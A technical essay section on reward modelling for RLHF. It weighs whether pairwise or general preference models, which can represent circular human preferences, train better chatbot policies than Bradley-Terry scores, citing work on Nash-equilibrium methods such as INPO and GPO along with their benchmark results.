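A pairwise model can represent preferences that no single score can, including circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The experiments with RLHFlow's models don't settle whether people's preferences over chatbot answers are circular often enough to matter. The best evidence for the pairwise model comes from a later training comparison, in which policies trained on its choices mostly did better than policies trained on the Bradley-Terry model's choices. However, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than people, judged those policies, and circular preferences are not the most likely reason for the gain.

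### What a single score rules out

The BT model requires preferences to be transitive, so if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. Ye and colleagues object that studies of human decisions contradict this, and that the problem is worse for groups than for individuals. (A standard reference on intransitive preferences is a 1969 article by the psychologist Amos Tversky.) Ye and colleagues add that BT models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice, which they take as a sign of a poor fit.

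Suppose raters compare three answers to one prompt and choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If every pair comes up equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best BT fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, which is no better than a coin toss. But a model that captured the cycle would match only 60% of the labels, and its average loss would be 0.673 instead of 0.693, so a weak cycle is easy to miss in training statistics.

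BT also fixes how strong preferences must be. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If raters choose A over C only 75% of the time, their preferences are still transitive, but BT can't fit all three rates.

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose 80% of raters are split evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the other 20% are split evenly among the three reverse rankings. A rater picked at random then has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, a 60% chance of preferring B to C, and a 60% chance of preferring C to A.

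Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, model intransitive preferences as majority votes. Each item has several scores, a noisy comparison on each score counts as one vote, and the item with more votes wins. With three scores, the model can represent cycles of any length and strength. They also prove that no parametric model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood, the property that keeps a fitting procedure from getting stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best fit. This limitation matters in classical statistics but hardly matters here, because large neural networks lack the property anyway.

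BT can still be exactly right for a group that disagrees. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe one such case in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, where every answer has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal error to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. The BT formula holds if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. BT can therefore model raters who differ at random around a shared standard, but not camps that want different things, as in the example above.

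### A game instead of a highest score

In a cycle there is no best answer to aim for, since a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. Ye and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is

P(raters prefer policy 1's answer) − (1/η) × drift₁ + (1/η) × drift₂.

Policy 1 is optimized to raise this number and policy 2 to lower it. "Drift" is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. A larger η reduces the penalty for drift.

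The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. Ye and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides use the same policy. When the penalty is small, no other policy beats it more than half the time on average.

For the 60% cycle, the equilibrium without a penalty is an equal mix of the three answers. Against a rival that always writes A, the mix wins 50% of the time when it also writes A, 40% when it writes B and 60% when it writes C, which averages 50%. The same holds against B and C. With a penalty, the equilibrium is still the equal mix if the starting model writes all three equally often. Otherwise, it shifts towards the starting model's frequencies.

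This goal is less obviously right for a chatbot. An equilibrium protects against the worst possible opponent, which makes sense in poker, but a user who likes A best would get it only a third of the time.

The game is close to ordinary RLHF when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, it becomes the difference between two scores, and each policy can maximise its own score regardless of the other. Ye and colleagues mention this version but keep the probability, "mostly for historical reasons".

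Their main guarantee covers online training, where each round adds new comparisons. One policy, the "main agent", plays the equilibrium of the preference model that best fits the data so far. The other, the "enhancer", looks for answers whose comparisons with the main agent's answers are most uncertain. After enough rounds, with high probability, the main agent has played at least one policy against which no rival does better than even by more than a chosen margin, after counting the penalties. The number of rounds depends on how complex the set of candidate preference models is. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

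The theorem assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates and that a computer can solve each round's game exactly. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model, so the practical version relies on approximations.

Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a fixed dataset, but it holds only if the data covers the answers of the equilibrium policy and its rivals. They doubt such coverage is achievable. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma, so a typical answer from one is about e⁴⁵⁶ times less likely under the other.

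### Do cycles explain the higher scores?

The pairwise model's lead on RewardBench more plausibly comes from reading both answers together than from capturing circular preferences. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and RewardBench compares only two at a time, so the lead isn't evidence of cycles. A model that scores each answer separately could in principle get every pair right, and Skywork's BT-trained model comes close. The lead is also concentrated in mathematics and code, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and preferences based on correctness can't be circular.

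The 70% accuracy figure is weak evidence too, because raters disagree with one another. Sun and colleagues work through an example in which the quality of answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution and raters choose between them exactly as BT predicts. If the standard deviation of quality is one unit on the raters' scale, only about 67.5% of labels favour the better answer, so a perfect BT model would score about 67.5% and no pairwise model could beat it. If quality varies about three times as much, the figure rises to 84%. These figures are calculated, not measured from real raters, but they show that 70% accuracy is compatible with BT being entirely correct.

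### Ranking several answers

Dong and colleagues chose the BT model to rank their own policy's answers because it takes less compute than a pairwise model, and they wrote that it "may be already satisfactory for our goal". A knockout tournament narrows the compute gap, but their recipe needs the worst answer as well as the best. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found both among eight answers with 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. They used four comparisons in the first round, three among the winners, three among the losers, and one to check that the best answer beats the worst.

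When preferences form a cycle, the winner of a knockout tournament depends on the order of the matches. With the three answers above, if the more popular answer in each match always advances, whichever answer sits out the first match wins the tournament. For example, if A meets B first, A advances and then loses to C. Comparing all the pairs avoids this, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and in this example the result is a three-way tie.

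Sun and colleagues offer another defence of single scores. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true score works equally well. They also propose replacing BT with an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. By this argument, predicting 88% when the true probability is 75% does no harm, because the order is still right.

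That argument suits RLHFlow's recipe, which keeps only the best and worst answers, but it has two limits. When preferences form a cycle, there is no correct order to recover. RLHFlow's length penalty also makes the size of the scores matter, since subtracting a fixed amount per character has less effect if all the score gaps double.

### Which model trains a better policy?

Ye and colleagues tested their method on Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with 60,000 training prompts from UltraFeedback. RLHFlow's Llama 3 pairwise model supplied the preferences. The online version ran for three rounds. In each, the policy generated four answers per prompt, a knockout tournament picked the best, and the researchers retrained a preference model on all the data collected so far. The resulting policy won 17.67% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 9.36% for the best policy trained on a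 fixed dataset and 4.63% for the starting model.

This shows that online training helped, but it doesn't show whether pairwise preferences did, because no run used a BT reward model to supply the labels. Online training also improved RLHFlow's BT-based recipe, from 22.5% to 31.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In the main evaluation, the online policy beat the best offline one 78% of the time, but the judge was the same pairwise model that had labelled the training data.

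*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, written by a group that includes Ye's collaborators Yuheng Zhang and Nan Jiang, reports the comparison that Ye and colleagues left out. Yuheng Zhang and colleagues started from RLHFlow's fine-tuned Llama 3 and trained it with iterative DPO, the method in RLHFlow's recipe, and with their own method, INPO. They ran each method twice, once with RLHFlow's BT model choosing the best and worst of eight answers and once with its pairwise model. In INPO, the policy plays against its current self. Each update raises the probability of answers that tend to win, while keeping the policy close to both its previous version and the starting model.

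| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, BT | AlpacaEval 2, pairwise | Arena-Hard, BT | Arena-Hard, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| INPO | 37.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 37.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for answer length. The pairwise model did better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 5 points in three of them and by almost nothing in the fourth. These results are the most direct evidence that its advantage carries over to training.

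Zhang and colleagues see the result as support for dropping the BT assumption, but cyclic preferences probably contributed little to it. Each prompt supplied only one training pair, the best answer against the worst, and one pair can't form a cycle. They also discarded pairs in which the "best" answer lost to the "worst", which a cycle could produce. A simpler explanation is that the pairwise model picked better answers, especially on technical questions. Under DPO, its whole advantage appeared on Arena-Hard, which consists of technical problems. Arena-Hard also has no length correction, and the published results don't give the policies' answer lengths, so longer answers could also explain some of the advantage.

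Changing the training method made a bigger difference than changing the preference model. INPO, the game-based method, beat iterative DPO on both benchmarks, by 9.1 and 5.1 points, even though INPO used the BT model and DPO used the pairwise model. A BT model's preferences are always transitive, so INPO helped even where its original justification didn't apply.

The table gives one result per policy, with no repeated runs. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained each of their policies three times, and standard INPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 on Arena-Hard. Their starting model and judges were different, but if scores varied about as much here, chance could explain INPO's 3.1-point gap on Arena-Hard, though probably not its 5.0-point gap on AlpacaEval 2.

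Nan and colleagues also found that INPO may almost never encounter a rare good answer, because it learns only from answers its own policy already tends to write. They construct a case where the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially as the drift penalty shrinks. Their successor to INPO, DENPO, searches for opponents that expose gaps in what the policy has learned. With its best setting, DENPO scored 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 55.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 45.8% and 50.8% for standard INPO.

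All of these policies learned from one of Skywork's reward models, which gives each answer a single score. The experiment therefore compares training methods and does not test whether pairwise models judge answers better. It is another case where game-based training worked well on preferences without cycles.

### Cycles at the cost of a single score

Some newer models can represent cycles without reading two answers together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a separate team from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Los Angeles, give each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version an answer has two numbers, (u, v), and the log-odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 are

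s = u₁v₂ − v₁u₂.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the model has no position bias. If v is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to u₁ − u₂, which is the BT model.

If each answer is drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, the formula gives the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Answers A, B and C form a cycle when they are 120 degrees apart, with each beating the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. The full model multiplies the log-odds by a factor that it learns from the prompt, and a factor of 0.47 would produce the 60% cycle. More pairs of numbers allow more complicated patterns. Eight answers need only eight runs of the language model, after which simple arithmetic gives all 28 comparisons.

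Other researchers have since built on this design. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) analyze a general form of it in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. They prove that a policy's shortfall from equilibrium shrinks with the square of the error in the estimated preferences, both for KL and for a broad family of other drift penalties. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model in reinforcement learning.

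Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could learn cycles by constructing some from UltraFeedback, such as preferring honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while a BT model predicted between 50% and 63%. Any ranking of three answers gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so a single score could not have done much better. But the cycles were artificial, so the test doesn't measure how often people's preferences are circular.

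On RewardBench, with both models trained on the same data, the new model averaged 82.3 against BT's 74.9 when built on Gemma-2B, and 91.9 against 90.6 when built on Llama 3.1 8B. On Reasoning, the Llama version scored slightly below BT, at 95.4 against 96.5. The new model can represent cyclic preferences but processes each answer separately, so this result fits the idea that RLHFlow's pairwise model gained on Reasoning by processing both answers together. The evidence is mixed, though, because the smaller Gemma version did gain on Reasoning.

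Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of reward model, in two sizes, using two game-based methods, SPPO (an earlier self-play method) and their own GPO. The AlpacaEval 2 results after three rounds are below, where "general" means the new model.

| Reward model size and method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, general | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
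| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the ordinary win rate, on which their general model always beat Bradley-Terry (BT), but BT always led after the length correction. This reversal probably occurred because policies trained with the general model wrote answers 17% to 65% longer.
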